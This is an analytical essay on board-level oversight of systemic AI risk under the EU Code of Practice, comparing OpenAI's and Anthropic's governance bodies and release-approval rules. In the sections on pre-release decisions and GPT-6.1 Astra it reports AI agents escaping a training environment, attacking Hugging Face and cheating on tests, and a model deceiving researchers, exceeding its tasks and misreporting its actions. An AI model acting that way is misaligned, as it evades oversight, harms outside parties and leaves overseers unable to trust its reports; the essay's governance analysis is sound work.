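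The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, warned readers not to expect any in the final version, and said that the drafters had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Their stated aims were to streamline, clarify and simplify. The commitment on responsibilities now had the three parts that remain in Commitment 8, and it referred to "all levels of the organisation" without naming the management body. Separate Measures set out the details.

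The table compares the two 2024 drafts with the final text for larger companies.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board or equivalent, for example through a risk committee | Part of the management body in its supervisory function, for example an audit or risk committee | Committee of the management body, or another suitable independent body |
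| Information for overseers | No minimum | At least everything documented for the authorities (possible indicator) | No minimum, but information is among the resources in Measure 8.2 |
| Internal audit | No reporting line to the board | Reports directly to the supervisors (possible indicator) | Internal audit or an equivalent supports whoever gives assurance to the overseeing body |
| Review of the safety framework | Every year, presented to the board | Adequacy at least every six months, reported to the supervisors | At least every 12 months, no recipient named |
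| Risk officer | No specific role | Supports and oversees risk management (possible indicator) | Supports and monitors, and can't also run research or products |

Some of the text became stricter, as the last row shows. The second draft called for a clear division between people who create risks and people who control them, while the final version bars the risk officer from running the core business. The second draft only "encouraged" a healthy risk culture, but Signatories now commit to promoting one.

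The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The final text instead lists non-retaliation as one of the seven indicators of a healthy culture, although EU whistleblower law continues to apply.

For directors, the most important provision dropped from the first draft is probably the minimum of information they would receive. That draft also required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report it used for its own decision. Together, the two provisions would have ensured that the regulator, the decision-makers and the supervisors worked from much the same evidence. The final Code contains neither, so the AI Office could receive a long and candid Model Report that no non-executive director has read.

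It isn't clear why this happened. In their statement on the final text, the lead drafters mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but don't explain individual changes. Companies may have objected, or the drafters may have thought the point too detailed. It was also never a firm proposal, since the second draft described its indicators as preliminary.

### What Article 41 demands

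The Code took the term "management body" from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, but adopted few of the duties that go with it. Article 41 applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, and concerns different systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. It requires the management body to approve the strategies and policies for handling those risks and review them at least once a year. The management body must also devote enough time to risk management, take an active part in the decisions, and ensure adequate resources. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and can't be removed without its prior approval.

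Only the duty about resources has a close match in the Code (Measure 8.2). The Code doesn't require a Signatory's directors to approve a policy each year or take part in decisions, and it doesn't protect the risk officer from dismissal. A platform's management body therefore has firmer duties over the spread of illegal posts than a Signatory's does over a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

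The two texts' different origins may explain much of this. The EU's legislators wrote Article 41 and could impose whatever duties they agreed on. The Code's drafters could only describe ways to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which doesn't mention boards. A detailed list of directors' duties might have looked like new law, and this could be one of the legal constraints the drafters had in mind. A Signatory could still adopt the Article 41 duties voluntarily, and most of them would fit into a one-page committee charter.

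### Wording that a company could use

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a fuller version might look like. It is written as the framework of an imaginary developer and is meant to cover both the Code and California's SB 53. METR cautions that it may not fully comply with either, and that it isn't a recommendation of what companies should do in the absence of regulation.

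In METR's text, "a board-level committee or other independent body" oversees the risk process and meets at least quarterly. Its members have enough expertise in risk, and they take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. Only the part about the committee or other body comes from the Code. In its footnotes, METR cites SaferAI's scoring criteria for the quarterly meetings and the expertise, and Schuett's paper on the three lines model for bypassing the chief executive. A company that wanted only the presumption could leave these additions out.

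The provisions on assurance also go further than the Code. The head of internal audit is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board, much as the second draft had proposed. The auditor can interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits. At least once a quarter, independent experts answer a list of questions, including whether the company's models are far more capable than the public knows and whether a small group of employees could end up controlling very powerful systems with little oversight. Employees can comment anonymously on the report, which then goes privately to the board and the relevant government bodies.

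METR turns the Code's indicators of a healthy culture into firm promises, including one that staff surveys will find employees comfortable raising concerns. A company can't guarantee that result, and SB 53 allows fines for breaking a published framework. It would be safer to commit to asking the question and acting on the answers.

The sentence on resources has a more serious flaw, because it says "our management will oversee allocation of appropriate resources" where the Code refers to management bodies. In an American company, "management" normally means the executives. A company using the sentence should write "the board" instead, because the original wording would give executives the one job in Commitment 8 that the management body can't hand to an independent council.

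## Which body should oversee systemic risk?

The Code lets a large Signatory give oversight to a committee of its non-executive directors or to "another suitable independent body", and offers no advice on choosing between them. A company that doesn't need the presumption can also leave oversight to its full board. If it prefers a committee, it can expand the role of the audit committee it probably already has, or set up a new one for risk or safety.

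### The full board

Larkfield, the hypothetical company with a chief executive and six non-executives on its board, could have its full board oversee systemic risk. No other body has as much power. The board can dismiss the chief executive, move money into testing or stop a release without approval from anyone above it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that oversight has to happen at board level, because senior managers left to themselves can favour short-term performance and ignore risk, whereas a board's job includes looking further ahead.

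Larkfield's board also has to deal with fundraising, acquisitions, executive pay and lawsuits, so it may spend only twenty minutes at the end of the afternoon on a long report about a model's hacking skill. Because seven people are responsible for the report, each can assume that another has read the appendix. The chief executive's presence also makes it awkward for the risk officer to tell the directors that a favourite launch isn't ready. The non-executives can ask the chief executive to leave for that item, but they have to remember to do it every time.

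### An audit committee with a wider remit

Campos and colleagues start from what ordinary companies do. A board typically has one committee that concentrates on risk, either an audit committee or a risk committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals, requires American listed companies to have an audit committee. Its members are independent directors, so the chief executive can't join. Internal auditors usually report to it.

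Larkfield could therefore add a paragraph on systemic risk to the audit committee's charter within a week. But the committee's main job is to make sure the accounts are right, and it is busiest at the end of each quarter, whatever the research team is doing. Its members are also used to asking how much a problem could cost the company, which leaves out most of the harm to outsiders.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have audit committees because they are publicly listed. But SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in 2025 and found little or nothing in them about a board committee for systemic risk.

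### A dedicated risk or safety committee

Banks and other financial firms often have a separate risk committee, which Campos and colleagues offer as a model for AI developers. Three of Larkfield's non-executives could meet for half a day before each major release, read the whole report, and question the risk officer without the chief executive present. The committee's charter could limit it to advising the board or give it the power to block a release itself.

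Specialists supported the idea of a board risk committee early on. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from the companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. One statement was that companies should have a board risk committee, and on average the respondents agreed with it and with the other 49. This is limited support, because they didn't have to choose between a risk committee and an audit committee, or between a risk committee and other uses of the money. Campos and colleagues also offer limited support, because they rely on what is normal in other industries and don't show that firms with risk committees have fewer disasters.

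A dedicated committee can fail even if its members work hard. The other directors may stop reading about systemic risk because it is now the committee's job. The committee also gets its power from the board, which can rewrite its charter or change its members if it becomes inconvenient. How much this matters depends on the details of the arrangement, and OpenAI has published more of these than most companies.

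### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee was much weaker at first than it is now. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were to send the full board recommendations on safety and security, the first within 90 days. Altman was therefore helping to write advice about the company he ran, and the board was free to ignore the advice. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined in June. Later that year, OpenAI reported that Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the board and the committee.

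In September 2024 the board passed a resolution giving the committee authority to oversee and review the company's safety and security practices. Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. By November 2025 the committee had four members, according to Fortune (2025).

By then OpenAI had restructured. A nonprofit had controlled its business since 2019. The company first proposed to end that control, then agreed to keep it after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On 28 October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to stockholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.

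Attorneys general supervise charities, so both states had to be satisfied. The conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

- It stays a committee of the Foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
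- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees, and receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything extra they receive on safety and security.
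- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

The last condition goes well beyond the duties of an ordinary Delaware director. An OpenAI director who accepted a small risk to strangers for a large profit would violate the company's certificate of incorporation, at least if the issue counted as one of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which issues that category covers.

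The committee's independence depends mostly on who sits on it. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and says that all of them except Kolter also sit on the company's board "to avoid fragmented governance". Three of the committee's four members in November 2025 were therefore supervising a company they also helped to direct. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

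To address this problem, the conditions required that a second Foundation director, besides the chair, be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. Christiano is a nonvoting observer on the company's board, so the appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors including the chair. California's condition is worded slightly differently, requiring "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" is the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. Christiano doesn't count if "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, but does if it means whoever is a director when the year ends. The second reading is more natural given the purpose of the rule, though OpenAI had written that a second director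 would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which suggests that it once expected to move an existing director.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. When the restructuring closed, it held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, and Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. A delayed release could shrink the fund the Foundation makes grants from. The committee's members aren't supposed to take this into account, but it is hard to check whether they do.

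Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That now looks too strong, since Kolter has testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It is less certain whether the committee has the resources to look closely. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time. The law would not prevent it from getting staff, since California's memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

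The same board can also weaken the committee. California must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly let the state veto one. The notice requirement still constrains OpenAI's board more than Larkfield's, whose directors could abolish their own risk committee without telling anybody.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

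Anthropic's independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is outside the company. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect and remove four of the seven board members, which it does through a special share. The board then oversees the company in the usual way.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in office in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker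 interviewed, thought this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes five classes of stock. The table shows them, with some details from Lichtenberg.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
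| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

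The founders' share decides almost everything that stockholders vote on, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the balance should shift towards the trustees as founders leave.

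For now the trust's majority is more fragile than the prospectus implies. The trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members", a term that counts vacant seats as well as filled ones. One of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the certificate of incorporation then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

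The trust's directors can also disagree with the trustees. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they have to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They have to do this even in decisions about safety, where OpenAI's certificate excludes stockholders' financial interests. The trustees can replace a director who gives those interests too much weight, but this is a slow way to influence an imminent release.

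### Who can override the trust

Stockholders' power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has changed over time, and some of its terms were never public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. It presents this as a protection for investors in what it calls a modest experiment. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, saw the same feature as a reason for doubt. It argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and that outsiders couldn't check because the terms were unpublished. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a supermajority of investors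 as able to terminate the trust.

The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October had no such mechanism. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is private.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the structure in the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee stock that has no economic rights and can vote on only a few matters. The arrangement is better than letting investors overrule the trust, since employees may care about the mission and the public can't buy their votes. But founders and employees also own stock, or expect to, and many would gain from a release that the trust's directors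 opposed. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff, along with its investors, forced the board to take Altman back.

### Anthropic's board committees

Anthropic's founders control more than half of the general vote, which makes it a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent committees for pay and nominations, but not from having an independent audit committee. So Anthropic must have at least one committee that its executives can't join, but Nasdaq's rules don't require that committee to look at anything like systemic risk.

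Anthropic's safety policy did not describe a designated risk committee when SaferAI scored it. The company could now easily close that gap by adding systemic risk to the audit committee's charter, or by asking some of the directors elected by the trust to form a safety committee. The second option seems better because no director elected by the founders would then be overseeing them.

### Is either one a "suitable independent body"?

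The Code's glossary defines "independent external", a term it applies to outsiders such as evaluators. Roughly, they must not depend on the Signatory for money or management, and must reach their conclusions free of its control. Measure 8.1 says only "independent", which the glossary doesn't define. The drafters may have meant the same thing and left out "external", but more likely they wanted something looser, because they could have used the defined term if they had wanted the stricter test.

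OpenAI's committee would probably fail the stricter test, because several of its members are directors of the company and the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price. It would easily pass a looser test that requires only that no executive is a member or can give the members orders. OpenAI could also avoid the issue by treating the Foundation's board as its management body, since the Foundation controls the company. The committee would then be an ordinary committee of that body, and OpenAI wouldn't need to prove its independence separately. Whether it can do this depends on whose board counts as the management body in a group of companies, which the Code doesn't settle.

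The trust does better on independence. Its trustees own no stock in Anthropic and don't work there, although their independence can be disputed because the founders had a part in choosing the first trustees and the trust can be overruled. It is harder for the trust to show that it is "suitable", a term the Code also leaves undefined. Oversight under the Code is continuing work that includes reading reports and questioning managers. The trustees do some of this, since Anthropic sends them its reports on models and consults them on changes to its safety policy, but their strongest power is over who sits on the board. The AI Office could reasonably ask how often they meet and whether the risk officer can come to them directly. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it named a committee of directors as the overseer and presented the trust as an additional check.

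Campos and colleagues are more generous, naming the trust as an example of a governing body separate from the board that can "fulfill a similar function". But choosing overseers is different from overseeing, and a company could choose them well and still have nobody who reads the test results.

### Whether outsiders do it better

The case for an outside body is about incentives. Directors owe duties to stockholders, often hold shares themselves, and may owe their seats to the founder whose plans they are examining. An outside trustee with no shares gains nothing from a launch. A body of such trustees seems the most likely to ask for a two-week delay when a rival is about to release something similar and waiting could cost a great deal of money.

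The objection to outside oversight is that outsiders know less and can do less. Everything a trustee learns about a model comes from the company, usually after the directors have seen it. OpenAI's arrangement shows how much work it takes to make up for this. Without a seat on the company's board, Kolter, the committee's chair, would not have received the board's papers, so the two states had to secure the chair a right to attend its meetings and receive them. Even then, the chair is guaranteed only what the company's directors get. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee had known about earlier escapes.

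The other weakness is authority, because legal power isn't worth much if staff and investors won't go along with it. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it couldn't make the dismissal last. A later review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of a safety concern, so the episode isn't a clean test of safety oversight. It is still the best-known example of an independent body at an AI company using its full power. Frazier called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same could be said of relying on any small group to stop something that everyone around them wants.

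Both arguments seem right, and they suggest dividing the work so that directors read reports and question managers while people outside the board choose those directors, since each group is better placed for its task. Larkfield would then have a risk committee of three non-executives with a written right to see any document, its own small staff, and the power to delay a release. An outside body would appoint the three and would have to agree before anyone could remove them or change the committee's charter. OpenAI already has most of the features of this committee, and Anthropic has most of those of the outside body. Having both would require Larkfield's founders to give up more control than either company's founders have, which is probably the main reason that no leading developer is known to have set up both.

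## Should the board decide whether a model is released?

A risk committee that can delay a release needs a rule about when to do so. The rule could let the chief executive decide and then report to the committee, or it could require a committee vote before any model reaches customers. The Code lets each company choose, although Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to describe how the company made the release decision.

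### Five degrees of involvement

Suppose Larkfield's executives want to release the model that can break into networks. The directors could take part in any of five ways, listed roughly from least to most control over that release:

1. They approve the safety framework and its risk limits in advance, and executives apply these to each model.
2. Executives decide on the release and tell the directors afterwards.
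3. Executives consult the directors before deciding, but don't have to take their advice.
4. Executives decide, and the directors can veto the release.
5. The directors approve each release, and nothing reaches customers until they do.

A veto and an approval rule differ most when the directors do nothing, because the company can then release the model under a veto but not under an approval rule. This matters because part-time directors with a full agenda will sometimes do nothing.

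A veto also requires the directors to know about a launch in advance. If they first hear of it on the news, they can only reverse it. Larkfield can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo attacks that criminals have already carried out with the model. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model.

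The control a board gains by approving the framework depends on what the framework contains. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Directors who approve a rule like that settle many later releases in advance, but they settle very few if the framework leaves the judgement to the chief executive.

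### Where the companies stand

The table places four companies on this scale. It is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the provisions that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute found in the frameworks of Naver and Meta.

| Company | Who decides on a release | What the board does | Degree of involvement |
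|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | The board or its risk committee | Makes the final decision | Approval |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Can review and reverse decisions | Veto, if the directors hear in time |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves the policy and receives risk reports; must approve a report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Framework approval and notice afterwards, with approval in one case |
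| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | Has no stated power over deployment | None stated |

Google DeepMind and xAI are missing because their frameworks don't make clear who can stop a release.

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model, and the Safety Advisory Group advises it. The leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for their recommendation. The board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", but OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to tell the directors before a launch. The conditions that Delaware and California set in 2025 strengthened the board's power by allowing its Safety and Security Committee to halt a release. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, quotes OpenAI's earlier promise that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can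 block a launch if it is briefed beforehand, but otherwise it can only withdraw a model that is already in use.

OpenAI's directors have less say over the framework itself. As with releases, the leadership decides on changes and the board can step in afterwards. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU requirements. Material updates to it go to the committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", with no stated right of approval. The Code does not address corporate groups, and OpenAI has dealt with this by having the Irish board oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the document does not state that the Irish directors have any power over a release.

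OpenAI and Anthropic also treat competition differently. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't need its board's approval to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The *Preparedness Framework* does require OpenAI to confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

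### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic has not given its board a new power over releases since it completely rewrote its policy in February, according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). That rewrite, version 3.0, introduced Risk Reports that cover all the company's publicly available models and some internal ones. It probably also introduced the rule on comparisons with competitors, since no later log entry mentions that rule. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, gave it approval over the choice of reviewers, and guaranteed it regular briefings. Versions 3.3 and 3.4, in May and July, mostly adjusted risk thresholds and the handling of reports.

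The board's approval applies to a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis, but the policy's rules about informing the board and getting its approval refer only to Risk Reports. Read literally, those rules would let Anthropic release such a model without a vote by the directors, on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. The purpose of the rules suggests that the directors should vote in this case too, and one extra sentence in the policy would settle the question.

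Directors may also have to vote without an outside opinion. At Anthropic, external reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment. The company hopes eventually to have the review completed before the directors see the report, but it hasn't promised this.

SaferAI couldn't find a designated committee in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but the company now has one. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. The July policy doesn't mention this committee, so its part in a release decision is unclear.

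### The case for a board decision

The argument for letting the board decide whether a model is released has three premises: a release can do more damage than the company is worth, executives have conflicting interests, and only the board ranks above the chief executive.

The premise about damage holds only for the worst cases. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured in October 2025, so it could have paid for a billion-dollar accident many times over. But the most dangerous biological weapons covered by Anthropic's policy could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and no company could compensate the victims.

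Boards already vote on mergers because a bad one can ruin the company. Releasing a model that has a small chance of causing a pandemic is at least as serious, even if the expected cost to the company looks modest. Stockholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so any damage beyond the company's value falls on other people.

It is easy to accept that there is a conflict of interest, but directors share some of it. Larkfield's non-executive directors answer to stockholders who would profit from the launch. OpenAI's board has a better claim to decide, because its directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the two states obtained. At an ordinary company, the conflict is a reason to give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from the release, whether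 or not that person is a director.

The board formally outranks everyone inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't bind the leadership. Anthropic's chief executive shares the final judgement with the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the officer is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation can replace directors, so the board isn't always the highest authority. A board's decision can also be reversed, as happened after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

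Sharma gives a more practical reason to involve the board. When a safety team asks for more time, the company may have already promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity, and the finance chief might expect a revenue shortfall that quarter. Directors can excuse executives from the revenue target, which the safety team has no power to do. Unless the board is willing to miss the target, the team has to argue with people whose own targets depend on the launch.

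Together these points make a strong case that somebody above the chief executive must be able to stop a release. They don't show that directors should approve every release, because that conclusion also assumes directors would judge a release better than the executives do, which is much harder to defend.

### Objections to board approval

Part-time directors can't know a model as well as the people who built and tested it. If seven of them spend an afternoon on a 200-page report, they are unlikely to find a technical mistake that the researchers missed. But directors also approve mergers without redoing the accountants' work. Before a release, they can ask whether the evaluators had enough time, whether anyone disagreed with the result, and what would have changed the executives' minds. These questions help most when the problem is pressure to launch, and least when everyone in the company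 has misunderstood what the model can do.

Releases also come quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and it was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Directors who had to approve every release would either delay harmless products or get used to voting yes. Anthropic had a similar problem with safety tests. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for prior board approval to be practical.

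One option is for the board to vote only on models that reach a new risk tier. GPT-6 Astra would have required a vote, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Executives could approve a later model that posed no new kind of danger. Directors would then vote perhaps once or twice a year, with enough time to prepare for each vote.

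The weakness of this rule is that managers usually decide which tier a model is in, and so whether the board gets a vote. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a practice that could partly fix this. The company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. If the same test decided when the board votes, executives would have to show that a vote was unnecessary before skipping it.

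The objection about accountability is harder to answer. If Larkfield's board approves a release that goes badly wrong, the directors who should investigate are the ones who voted for it, and the executives can reply that the board agreed with them. A company can reduce this problem by making the chief executive sign a written recommendation, giving the vote to the risk committee, and leaving the later review to the other directors or an outside body. That keeps the executives responsible for their advice, though the other directors may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. A veto raises some of the same difficulty, because directors who knew about a release and did not block it also took part in the decision.

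Stopping a release costs money. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, the finance chief should calculate how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay. The 90 days are a stress test, not a recommended delay. If a delay that long would cause a financial crisis, the directors can't afford to use their veto. Sharma also wants any override of a pause to be recorded before the release, with the reasons and the name of the person responsible, so that a chief executive can't release the model first and explain later.

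### Decisions before release

A vote on releases can come too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still training it. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no release for a board to veto. The agents had escaped from a training environment and were trying to cheat on their tests, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

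Companies' rules cover development and internal use, but they give directors little part in these decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to sell it. The framework also applies to powerful agents that only employees use. The company's leadership makes the final decisions, and the board can reverse them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to approval "for continued development and internal use" without saying who gives it.

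At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans as well as releases. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than it has already analysed publicly. Its next Risk Report must explain how it decided to start using the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The directors therefore hear about many internal decisions only after staff have started using the model.

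OpenAI made several decisions of this kind in the summer of 2026. Its *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer. These used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place.

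Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. But somebody has to judge how much time is enough, and Axios points out that market pressure will affect that judgment. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether its directors were involved in the pause or the restart.

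A board can't approve every training run, since researchers start and stop them constantly. It could reserve for itself a few decisions that are rare and easy to identify, such as restarting a large run after a serious incident or giving staff wide access to a model in a new risk tier. The restart on 28 August would have suited a vote because the directors could have checked the evidence that OpenAI had met the new requirements without judging the research.

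### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, the following month. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

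*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but it isn't clear exactly what the bar was. It may have been the predecessor's score or a fixed pass mark. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists lying to a user as evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, but it doesn't set a pass mark for honesty, so directors would not have settled this case in advance by approving it.

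It is also unclear who decided. OpenAI presented the choice as the company's own and does not appear to have disclosed any role for its board or its Safety and Security Committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the decision would have belonged to the chief executive or someone they had designated. The committee could have reviewed the decision or pressed for it privately. It does sometimes intervene, since Zico Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay, but nothing public connects the committee to this model.

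If the executives acted alone, the case is evidence against the idea that they will always choose to launch. It is weak evidence, because they had relatively little to lose by stopping. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a new model, and another public failure so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been embarrassing. The decision would have been harder if a rival had just taken the lead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

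The case also shows a gap in having the board vote only when a model reaches a new risk tier. GPT-6 Astra had already reached OpenAI's highest level for hacking, and the reported problems with its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, were dishonesty and overstepping rather than a new capability. Under such a rule, the board might never have voted on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Larkfield could avoid this by requiring its risk committee to approve a release when tests can't rule out a new tier, when the model does worse than its predecessor on an important safety test, when the risk officer objects, or when the case for release depends on what competitors are doing. For other models, the executives could decide after giving the committee a week's notice and the chance to veto. Under this rule, the committee would have voted on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra only if the executives had wanted to release it despite the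 results.

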